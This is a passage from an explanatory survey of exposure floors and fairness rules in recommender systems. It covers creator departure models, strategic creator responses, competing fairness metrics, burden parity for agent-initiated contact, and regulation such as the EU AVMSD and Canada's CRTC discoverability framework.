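Even with a threshold of 10%, the floor does more for group 3 than for users as a whole. For simplicity, suppose creator 2 is certain to stay with at least 21 recommendations a month and to leave with fewer. A floor for creator 2 alone reduces relevance by 5.5 points a month, as calculated earlier, but prevents a loss of 7 points a month in group 3, whose ten members would each fall from 0.9 to 0.2 if the creator left. The net gain is 1.5 points a month from the second month on, which makes up for the first month's loss by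 the fifth month.

The gain disappears at 24 recommendations, or 11.4% of exposure. A floor for creator 2 therefore raises total relevance only if the threshold is between 4.8%, which creator 2 gets without a floor, and 11.4%. Above 11.4%, the floor can still be a good way to protect a small group, but other users lose more than the group gains.

A 10% floor for all three creators would give users a total of 164.6 points a month, less than the 182 they would get if creators 2 and 3 were allowed to leave. Floors scaled to each creator's relevance would avoid this loss, because they would keep creator 2 and let creator 3 leave.

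### Theory: enough exposure to survive, or none

Several theoretical papers examine what a platform should do if it cares only about users but knows that neglected creators will leave. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, give an example with six users and three providers, each of whom needs two users per period to continue. Sending every user to their favourite provider produces 10.2 points of relevance in the first period (with one free parameter set to 0.1), but the third provider gets only one user and leaves, which lowers the total to 8.2 in every later period. If the platform instead moves two users who are almost indifferent between providers, at a loss of 0.2 points each, all three providers stay and the total is 9.8 in every period.

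The researchers prove that if demand is stable and the platform knows all preferences and thresholds, the best long-run policy repeats one plan in every period. The plan gives each provider either at least the exposure it needs to survive or none. Users' interests alone are therefore enough to justify minimum exposure, but only for the providers worth keeping. Choosing those providers is NP-hard, though a fast method can guarantee at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible total.

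In their simulations, this kind of planning helped most when some topics were much more popular than others. The average number of surviving providers rose from 34.4 to 42.0 in that case, and from 43.8 to 48.0 when topics were equally popular. Average user welfare improved in both cases, but some of the users who had been best served became worse off. More providers also survived when users gained less from each further recommendation, because users then lost less when a later one went to a provider that needed exposure.

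*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) shows that keeping a creator on the platform can raise or lower visitor satisfaction, depending on how many visitors want that creator. Suppose a platform has 100 visits a month and two creators, and each visitor wants only one of them. Creator 2 needs 60 visits a month to stay. If half the visitors want creator 2, the platform can keep creator 2 by redirecting ten of the other visitors, which satisfies 90% of visitors. If it doesn't, creator 2 leaves and only 50% get what they want. If just 10% want creator 2, keeping creator 2 satisfies 50% of visitors, while letting creator 2 leave satisfies 90%.

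They prove that never subsidising creators and always keeping all of them can each cause a platform losses that grow in proportion to the number of visits. Any platform that doesn't know how much exposure creators need can face the same kind of losses. The platform could ask creators, but those who expect a subsidy have a reason to exaggerate.

A floor can also keep creators from leaving after a chance shortfall, while redirecting few visits. In another of their examples, each creator needs 40 visits out of 100, and visitors are equally likely to want either one. Both creators usually get enough, but in about 3.5% of months one of them falls short by chance and leaves for good, which amounts to a 35% risk within a year. A controller that tracks exposure could prevent this by redirecting a few visits late in a bad month, and in most months it wouldn't need to redirect any.

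Users can leave too, which makes both neglecting creators and subsidising them riskier. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which creators leave if their audience is too small and users leave if any recommended creator suits them too badly. In this model, always showing users their favourites can do arbitrarily badly in the long run compared with the best plan. But showing users creators they dislike can also drive them away permanently. If one worthless recommendation were enough to make someone leave, the platform would lose a tenth of its users in the first month under the 10% floor for creator 3.

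Huttenlocher and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result in every case. In practice, they suggest starting with the creators who have the smallest potential audience and giving them as many suitable users as possible. In *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025) study platforms that can grow, where more creators attract more viewers and vice versa. They similarly warn against maximising immediate relevance and recommend spreading exposure among groups of providers.

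### What do data on real creators show?

There is some evidence, at least from Reddit, that exposure motivates creators to produce content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a study by Srinivasan (2024), in which anonymous Reddit users' posting responded strongly to the attention they received, even though they had little chance to earn money or a reputation from it. This doesn't show that creators quit when exposure falls below a particular level.

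Huttenlocher and colleagues describe findings by Qian and Xie (2022) about the streaming service Twitch. When a star left, production and viewing fell in closely related categories, and smaller creators of similar content put in less effort. If a platform meets an exposure floor by demoting a category's most popular creators and they leave, the floor could hurt the creators it was meant to help. However, the findings concern stars who left, not small creators who had too little exposure.

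*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) analysed creators' earnings in March 2018, 2021 and 2024 on Patreon, where fans pay creators a subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so earnings there partly reflect attention on other platforms. Among creators who used only Instagram to reach their audience, earnings became much more concentrated between 2021 and 2024. The researchers fitted a power law to high earners, which implies that about one in 13 creators earning at least a given amount in 2021 earned at least ten times that amount. By 2024, the share was about one in seven.

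Despite this concentration, Facebook was the only platform with fewer creators in the 2024 data than in the 2021 data. This is weak evidence against a mass exit, because newcomers could have replaced many creators who quit. Strauss and colleagues compare three separate months rather than following individuals, and they exclude anyone who earned $10 a month or less, which probably includes many of those closest to quitting. They also can't separate the effect of algorithms from differences in audiences or in how readily fans pay.

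### Relabelling, filler and extra accounts

Creators can also respond by changing what they make, or only how they label it. Ben-Porat and Torkan describe earlier models in which a writer chooses between topics such as sport and economics based on the exposure each brings. An equal-exposure policy can make switching categories very attractive. In the earlier example with 100 items in categories of 50, 30, 12, 6 and 2, an item in the largest category gets 0.4% of all exposure. If its creator moves it to the smallest category, which then has three items, it gets 6.7%, nearly 17 times as much. Under a 5% floor, the same move increases its exposure by only about 70%.

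The policy works as its supporters hoped if the creator starts making real content for the neglected category. If the creator only changes the label, exposure reports show the same improvement, but users see the same content as before. Relabelling is harder when the platform infers categories from the content itself. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), which models creators competing for exposure, notes that creators can change the features of their content but often don't know how the algorithm will interpret the change.

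Guaranteed exposure can also reward creators for making poor items. Suppose a guaranteed place is worth €50 to a creator, a good item costs €30 to make and a poor one costs €1. If the category gets its place regardless of quality, the creator makes €49 from a poor item and €20 from a good one. If only good items qualify, the creator loses €1 on a poor item. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model of an ad-funded platform. When the algorithm shows viewers everything in their preferred category regardless of quality, creators make no effort, quality collapses and viewers leave.

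The policy that maximises advertising revenue in their model has what they call an attention cliff: creators below a certain ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount. The platform shows some content to people who won't enjoy it, because the larger audience motivates its creator to produce better work for those who will. In a small category, only very able creators are worth supporting like this, and the platform may drop the category altogether. The model therefore supports giving some creators more exposure than viewers' preferences justify, but not guaranteeing a minimum for every category. It also assumes that each creator has one fixed category that the platform can observe, which rules out relabelling.

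*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) makes a related point about newcomers, who decide how much to invest before the platform knows how good they are. Their decision depends on how much additional exposure better work would bring. A platform could guarantee newcomers a small trial audience and make any further exposure depend on how that audience responds.

Creators can gain exposure by splitting their accounts when the guarantee applies to each account. With a 10% floor per creator, creator 3 could open a second account and get 20% of exposure. A floor for the whole category removes this incentive unless the platform divides the category's exposure equally among accounts. Setting targets by the number of items, as Xu and colleagues do, also removes it, but lets a provider gain exposure by uploading more items, whatever their quality.

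These arguments show which responses would benefit creators, not how often creators choose them. An experiment in *Breaking User-Centric Agency* suggests how checks could help. A language model wrote a personalised promotion for each item. Restricting the promotions to facts the platform could verify in its catalogue reduced the rate of strong exaggeration to 0.5% on one dataset and 2.0% on another, and kept about 90% of the improvement in accuracy. The researchers also left control of exposure with the platform, because they expected items that bid for their own exposure to inflate their claims. A platform could likewise base category membership on facts it can check, such as where a film was produced, although a viewpoint is harder to check than a country.

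Rankings based only on user preference also encourage manipulation. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move towards sensational formats that attract engagement, and that the reward for early engagement helps explain click farms, which sell fake views. An exposure floor reduces the reward for inflating engagement, since part of the exposure no longer depends on engagement, but it increases the reward for getting into a category the floor protects.

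## Which shares should categories get, who decides, and when does exposure do harm?

The choice of fairness rule can reverse which of two categories gets more exposure. Suppose 1,200 users with the same tastes each see one item, and 10% of those shown an item from category A click on it, compared with 5% for category B. The table shows how five rules would divide the users between the categories.

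| Rule | See A | See B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 1,200 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 20% floor | 960 | 240 | 96 | 12 |
| Equal opportunity | 800 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Equal exposure | 600 | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| Equal impact | 400 | 800 | 40 | 40 |

De Pasquale and colleagues define impact and opportunity as follows, for category c and N users:

impact(c) = (1/N) · Σ over users u and items i in c of y(u, i)

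opportunity(c) = [Σ over users u and items i in c of v(rank of i in u's list)] / [Σ over users u and items i in c of r(u, i)]

Here y is 1 if the user engages with the item and 0 otherwise, v is the position weight, and r is the item's relevance to the user. Equal impact means every category gets the same amount of engagement. Equal opportunity means every category gets the same exposure per unit of relevance, so it is the same as the relevance-proportional policy.

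De Pasquale and colleagues also call opportunity the "true positive rate", which normally means the fraction of relevant cases that a system finds. But their formula counts all of a category's exposure, so a platform can satisfy the opportunity criterion while showing the category to users who don't want it.

### The case for each rule, and what it overlooks

A floor on a category's exposure protects minority views and small genres with little loss of preference fit, because the platform can show them first to the users who mind least and allocate the rest of the exposure by preference. A floor also suits aims that have a threshold, such as keeping a creator in business. There is no mathematical reason to choose 5% over 3% or 10%, but an operator can make the number less arbitrary by deriving it from a purpose. For example, if users look at about 20 items a day and the aim is for them to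 come across local news daily, the floor should be around 5%.

With equal exposure, the operator doesn't have to judge which category deserves more. This is an advantage when the operator shouldn't make that judgement, as with candidates in an election. In an election, the number of categories is also known from the ballot. For topics or viewpoints, someone has to draw the boundaries, and the shares depend on where they draw them.

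Relevance-proportional exposure follows demand without giving the whole page to a category that is only slightly more relevant. But it relies on the platform's estimates of demand, which may be wrong for categories that were rarely shown in the past. In the earlier example, 30% of users would click on a local news item and 20% on a celebrity item, but the model estimated 3% and 20%. The local item should therefore get 60% of the exposure the two items share, but would get only 13% under the model's estimates. De Pasquale and colleagues add that creators with enough support can improve their skills, so a rule based on current relevance may also give too little exposure to categories that could improve.

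Equal impact makes sense if low engagement comes from a disadvantage that the platform wants to correct. For instance, users may skip women's football because they have seen little of it and don't know the players. Extra exposure lets the category build an audience and gives the model feedback to learn from. But the rule gives the most exposure to whatever people want least, whether the cause is unfamiliarity or poor quality.

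In the example with three creators and 210 users, preference-only recommendations deliver 189 points of relevance, and equal exposure delivers 96. Equal opportunity gives the creators about 158, 51 and 1 recommendations and delivers 168 points, 11% less than preference-only recommendations. Under equal impact, the other two creators can't get more engagement than creator 3, who can get at most one click. So the platform would have to show creator 3 to nearly everyone, and total relevance would fall to 3 points.

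Strict equal impact is therefore hard to defend for categories that differ greatly in appeal. Temporarily boosting a category, then checking whether engagement has grown, would serve the same purpose with less harm to users.

### Splitting a category changes every equal share

Suppose a news site divides exposure equally among politics, sport and culture. An editor then splits sport into football and other sports, while the articles and readers stay the same. Each of the four categories now gets 25%, so sport as a whole rises from 33% to 50%, and politics and culture each lose a quarter of their exposure.

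Under equal exposure, splitting one of m categories in two raises its combined share from 1/m to 2/(m + 1) and lowers every other share to 1/(m + 1). With five categories, the combined share rises from 20% to 33%. Equal impact has the same problem, with clicks in place of exposure. A 5% floor is less sensitive to splits. Splitting sport into football and other sports doubles its guaranteed minimum to 10%, but nothing changes if each part was already getting more than 5%. Relevance-proportional shares don't change, because the relevance of the two parts adds up to the relevance of the whole.

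A platform can reduce the problem by dividing exposure between broad categories first and then within each of them. Splitting sport into smaller categories would then change exposure only within sport. But somebody still has to choose the broad categories, and a dispute about whether a country has two political camps or five would move to that level. The platform should at least fix the list before seeing how much exposure each version would produce, and calculate the shares under a few other reasonable lists. If a category's share doubles under one of them, the result depends too heavily on the choice of list for "equal" to mean much.

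### Equal exposure and unequal benefit

Two papers from 2026 question whether exposure is the right thing to equalise. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, point out that providers want different things from a ranking. A new brand may mainly want people to see its name, while an established one wants sales. They calculate a provider's expected gain each time a user looks at one of its items as

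gain per look = value of a look + chance of a sale × value of a sale

Each provider has its own values for a look and for a sale. The platform tries to give every provider the same ratio of actual gain to expected gain. Exposure fairness is the special case in which a look is worth 1 to every provider, a sale adds nothing, and expected gain equals average relevance.

For example, suppose two brands share 1,000 looks, and 20% of looks at either brand lead to a sale. The new brand values a look at 1 point and a sale at 2, so it gains 1.4 points per look. The established brand values only sales, at 10 points each, and gains 2 points per look. With 500 looks each, they gain 700 and 1,000 points. To equalise their gains, the platform has to give the new brand 588 looks and the established one 412.

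In simulations, Tu and colleagues' ranking method balanced relevance and this kind of fairness better than existing methods did. But the method depends on knowing what each provider values. Tu and colleagues suggest using prices, production costs or the fees that providers are willing to pay for promotion. If the platform relied on providers' own reports instead, the established brand could increase its share of looks from 41% to 58% by saying that a sale was worth only 5 points. Somebody also has to decide what gain each provider should expect, which is essentially the same question as what share each should get.

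*Beyond Exposure* replaces exposure in the running total with income, to account for exposure whose value depends on context. People looking for a restaurant at lunchtime are more likely to order than people browsing in mid-afternoon, and a breaking news story earns most in its first hours. The paper multiplies each item's exposure by the income one unit of exposure brings at that moment, and requires total income to be proportional to relevance.

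Suppose two equally relevant restaurants each get 1,000 views in a month, so an exposure report would show them as equal. If a view is worth €0.50 at mealtimes and €0.05 at other times, a restaurant that gets 800 of its views at mealtimes earns €410, while one that gets 200 at mealtimes earns €140.

The researchers tested their method on standard ranking datasets with added income patterns based on advertising and e-commerce logs. Their method divided income more fairly than exposure-based methods adapted to the same goal, and its relevance stayed competitive. Because the income patterns were partly synthetic, the test is better evidence that equal exposure can hide unequal income than of the size of the gap on real platforms.

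Both approaches suit marketplaces, where providers aim to earn money, better than they suit news. If a target is meant to help citizens encounter minority viewpoints, a publisher's income is a poor measure of success. A rule based on income could also give extra exposure to a seller whose sales are low because the product is overpriced.

### What a monthly total can hide

If a tenth of a platform's visits take place between midnight and six in the morning, the platform can meet a category's 10% exposure target by giving it all the exposure in those hours and none during the day. A controller that plans ahead may produce this schedule, because it promotes the category when doing so reduces relevance least. That is good for users if the people awake at night want the category. But the measured loss can also be small because the platform has little else that suits their tastes.

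A category's total exposure also doesn't show which users saw it. A platform could meet the target by showing the category to users with no interest in it, like the 200 users to whom creator 3 is worthless, or only to existing fans. On the 51/49 front page, perfect personalisation gives left-leaning and right-leaning articles nearly equal exposure, yet each reader sees their own side first.

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple model in which this kind of personalisation polarises opinion. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1. Seeing content with stance r changes it to (1 − α)x + αr, where α is how strongly content influences the user. The platform shows content with stance 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.95 and 0.05 after 20 items. With equal numbers of users on each side, each stance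 gets half the exposure throughout.

In the model, people move towards whatever they see. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that real engagement is more complicated, since people sometimes engage with content that offends them. If a policy is meant to show people other views, a minimum for each user, which De Pasquale and colleagues also define, is a better target than a total for the whole platform. The per-user minimum reduces preference fit more, because the platform can no longer meet the quota by showing the category to the users who like it best.

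*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that equal averages can also hide different chances of being seen at all. Suppose two equally relevant dentists compete for the top result in two searches, and each searcher looks only at that result. If the platform tosses a coin for each search, each dentist gets one look on average but has a 25% chance of getting none. If the dentists take turns, each is certain to get one.

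Balagopalan and colleagues compare the whole probability distribution of the total attention a person receives with the distribution that their relevance would produce. They measure unfairness as the largest gap between the two for any individual. They prove that, for a useful class of gap measures, unfairness to groups can't exceed the worst unfairness to any individual, so reducing that worst case also limits unfairness to groups.

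This standard is debatable. If each dentist is relevant with a probability of one half in each search, the measure rates the coin toss as fairer than taking turns, because only the coin toss matches the relevance distribution exactly. Yet many dentists would prefer the guaranteed exposure of taking turns.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the chance that an item's actual looks will differ from its expected total by a given percentage. If looks are independent, an item expected to get 100 looks has at most a 4% chance of ending up 30% or more above or below that number. For an item expected to get ten, the bound guarantees nothing. Exposure reports based on position weights are therefore much less informative about obscure items than about whole categories.

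Attention can also be bad for the person or group that gets it. If one dentist comes first in searches for good dentists and another comes first in searches for dentists with malpractice complaints, they get equal exposure, but only the first benefits. Balagopalan and colleagues found that rankings can look fairer than they are when a measure ignores whether a query is positive or negative, a problem they call "fairwashing". Similarly, a political party could get its full share of news exposure through reports of its scandals.

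Each separate target a platform sets for an hour, user group or tone of coverage leaves it fewer harmless swaps. It would be more practical to report exposure in all these breakdowns and set binding targets only for the ones that matter to the policy's purpose. Those might be exposure at mealtimes for restaurants, or the number of users who see each viewpoint at least once a week.

### When equal exposure means unequal harm

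Most research on fair exposure assumes that attention is good for whoever gets it. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where it often isn't. On some dating platforms and messaging services, software agents can now start conversations on a user's behalf. People who welcome these messages benefit from them, but for others they are unwanted.

The researchers compare two kinds of equality between groups of recipients. Exposure parity means that the platform contacts the same fraction of each group. Burden parity means that members of each group get the same number of unwanted contacts on average. A group's burden is

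burden = fraction of the group contacted × (1 − average willingness of those contacted)

Their theorem assumes that the platform contacts the most willing members of each group first. Both kinds of parity can then hold together only if the people contacted in the two groups are equally willing on average. If one group is less willing, contacting equal fractions gives it a larger burden, so the platform has to contact a smaller fraction of that group to equalise the burden.

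Suppose a platform contacts 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. If the chosen men welcome 90% of the contacts and the chosen women 83%, the men receive 10 unwanted contacts and the women 17. Contacting fewer women reduces their burden in two ways, because there are fewer contacts and the platform can leave out the least willing of the 100. The core of the proof is that a group's burden always rises with the fraction contacted, so the less willing group reaches any given burden at a lower fraction.

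The platform could technically achieve both parities by deliberately contacting less willing men, but this would harm men without helping women. The assumption that the platform contacts the most willing people first rules out this option.

Leshchikova and colleagues estimated the size of the conflict using a survey of 2,499 dating-platform users, in which women were 0.30 standard deviations less willing than men to talk to another person's agent. The table shows the results for different numbers of contacts. "Burden ratio" is women's burden divided by men's, and the last column compares equal contact rates with contacting whoever is most willing, regardless of gender.

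| People contacted | Burden ratio at equal contact rates | Women's contact rate for equal burden, relative to men's | Welcome contacts lost at equal contact rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 | 0.70 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.2% |

Equal contact rates hardly reduce the number of welcome contacts, so a platform that looked only at efficiency would miss their harm to women. When the platform contacts 10% of people, equal rates leave women with 69% more unwanted contacts per person than men.

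If an audit measures only contact rates, prediction errors can make a platform look fairer while increasing such a burden. In a simulation based on the survey, doubling the error in women's willingness scores raised their contact rate from 62% to 90% of men's. This happened because the platform picked more women who only seemed willing, which also raised the burden ratio from 0.73 to 1.61.

The survey covered one platform and measured what people said they would welcome, not how they reacted to real messages. The theorem also holds when unwanted contact hurts some groups more than others, except in the special case where the differences in willingness and in harm cancel out.

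The groups in the theorem are people who receive attention, but most exposure policies concern the content that users see. The conflict still arises when a platform has to show a category at equal rates to different groups of users. For example, if a platform must show graphic war reporting equally often to refugees and to other readers, and refugees want it less, then refugees get more unwanted exposure, even if the platform picks the most interested people in each group.

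Whether equal exposure or equal burden matters more depends on what a person loses by being left out. Someone who never sees an advert for an affordable flat may miss out on a home, which is a good reason to equalise exposure. Someone who doesn't get a message from a dating agent loses much less, so equalising the burden seems more reasonable. Leshchikova and colleagues argue that in either case the platform should respect opt-outs and consent before it considers any fairness goal.

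### False and abusive content

A rule that guarantees exposure to every category will guarantee it to hoaxes if they are defined as a category. Equal shares for "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are a plot" would treat a factual question as a matter of taste. Allocating exposure in proportion to relevance can also do harm, because people engage with content that enrages them and a model may count that engagement as demand.

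The simplest solution is to decide which items are eligible before dividing exposure among categories. Eligibility should depend on accuracy and abuse, with the same standard for all viewpoints. An accurate article that argues against a vaccine mandate then qualifies, while an article with invented death figures doesn't, whichever side it supports. If a category has too few eligible items to fill its share, the platform should accept the shortfall instead of lowering the standard.

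Exposure targets can also be upper limits. Brantley and colleagues give the example of capping total exposure to spam when the spam filter is imperfect. The platform multiplies each item's exposure by the probability that it is spam and adds up the results. For instance, a post with 10,000 looks and a 2% probability adds 200 expected looks at spam, and a post with 500 looks and an 80% probability adds 400. The platform can therefore limit harm without deciding whether each doubtful post is spam.

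The cap works as intended only if the probabilities are accurate for every category. If the filter overestimates the probability that posts in a minority language are spam, the cap will push those posts down, and a floor for that language would then work against the cap. The platform can use both rules if it regularly has people check a sample of the flagged posts in each protected category.

### Who should set the targets?

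A controller that guarantees 10% of exposure to local news can also guarantee 10% to a government's achievements. Leshchikova and colleagues similarly say that their own method could concentrate unwanted contact on one group as easily as equalise it. Whoever defines the categories, decides which items belong to them, or chooses the position weights can also change who gets seen without changing the official target.

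Users, platform operators and regulators could each set targets. The easiest case is a user who wants to buy more from local sellers, since the target mainly affects that user's own lists. But voluntary targets won't help a category that few people think to ask for.

Platform operators have the data and can adjust an exposure target quickly, but their commercial interests may lead them to promote content they own or content that suits advertisers. Regulators can act for people who have no influence on the platform, and courts can review their decisions. However, a government that decides how much attention viewpoints get has a dangerous power over public debate, even if its first target is harmless.

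The risk is smaller for categories based on checkable facts than for viewpoints, which an official would have to judge. A regulator could therefore require platforms to publish a policy for viewpoints without setting the shares itself. Platforms should publish the category definitions, the target, the exposure delivered and the relevance given up to reach the target. An expiry date would also help, because the people who set a target would have to defend it again with evidence of its effects.

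### A share of what?

Laws and contracts often set a category's share of something other than attention, such as titles in a catalogue. A service can have 300 European titles in a catalogue of 1,000 and never show one on its home page. Even when a category gets 30% of each visible list, its exposure can vary widely. The table shows how much exposure three titles in a list of ten get, depending on their positions.

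| Places | Logarithmic weights | Reciprocal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 47% | 63% |
| 8 to 10 | 20% | 11% |

The EU's main rule, Article 13(1) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, requires member states to ensure that on-demand services have at least 30% European works in their catalogues and give these works prominence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European works in the AVMSD*. The article doesn't quantify prominence, which is closer to exposure than catalogue share is. In July 2026, the EU's media regulators called for changes to the directive in the European Media Board's *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026). The European Commission had not proposed any by late November, when it postponed the revision to the first quarter of 2027, as the trade publication Satellifacts reported in *Directive SMA* (2026).

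Canada has gone further towards regulating what audiences are shown, but has not set a numerical target. Under its Online Streaming Act of 2023, streaming services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming", as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*. In May 2026, the country's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), published a framework for applying this duty. The framework defines content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for it. This definition is much closer to exposure in a ranked list than a catalogue quota is.

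The CRTC decided that standard targets would be premature because there is no widely accepted way to measure visibility across platforms, and services don't all use the official definition of Canadian content. A playlist labelled "Canadian" may therefore contain songs that don't meet that definition. Instead, each service will have to make measurable commitments, which the CRTC will write into that service's conditions. The expected outcomes include making Canadian and Indigenous content easy to access and promoting it prominently, as the law firm Blakes explains in *CRTC establishes new frameworks for discoverability and Canadian programming expenditures*.

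During the consultation, foreign services generally opposed detailed obligations and said they already made Canadian content easy to find. The Directors Guild of Canada wanted platforms to report how their recommendations bring content to viewers. Such reports would be useful before setting any target, because a regulator can't tell whether a 10% floor would change anything without knowing what share of attention Canadian content already gets. The CRTC has the legal power to demand audience data.

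The framework has since become part of a trade dispute. Canada's efforts to regulate streaming contributed to the end of trade talks with the United States, but in August 2026 the CRTC said it would go ahead, though it was still finalising the dates of its proceedings (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). An industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised objections to the discoverability rules with American trade negotiators (Collins, 2026, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*).

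Canadians also disagree about which government has the authority to set such rules. Quebec has a law on French-language streaming content, Bill 109, which had not taken effect by late August 2026. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online* that the law is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. He expects the federal government to support a court challenge.

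A settlement between Meta and US authorities dealt with who sees an item rather than how much exposure a category gets. According to Brantley and colleagues (2024), Meta had to show each housing advert equally to all protected groups over the advert's lifetime. Because the target applied to each advert separately, Meta couldn't meet it by showing good flats to one group and equal numbers of poor ones to another. But a lifetime total doesn't account for when people see the advert. If a landlord lets a flat on day three of a ten-day advert, people who see the advert on day eight count towards parity but can't get the flat.

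Private contracts can also guarantee visibility. In advertising, a brand's "share of voice" is its share of the advertising in a market or on a platform. In recommendations, producers can pay for guaranteed listings. Rio and colleagues let these fall short of the target by a tolerance that can start at twice its final value and shrink towards the end of the period. With a 30% target and a final tolerance of 10% of that target, the producer is guaranteed 27% by the end but only about 24% early on. A producer paying for a launch week should therefore ask for a shorter period.

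The contract should also state whether it guarantees a share of listings or of exposure. In a ranked list of ten under logarithmic weights, a producer guaranteed 30% of the listings could get from 20% to 47% of the exposure.
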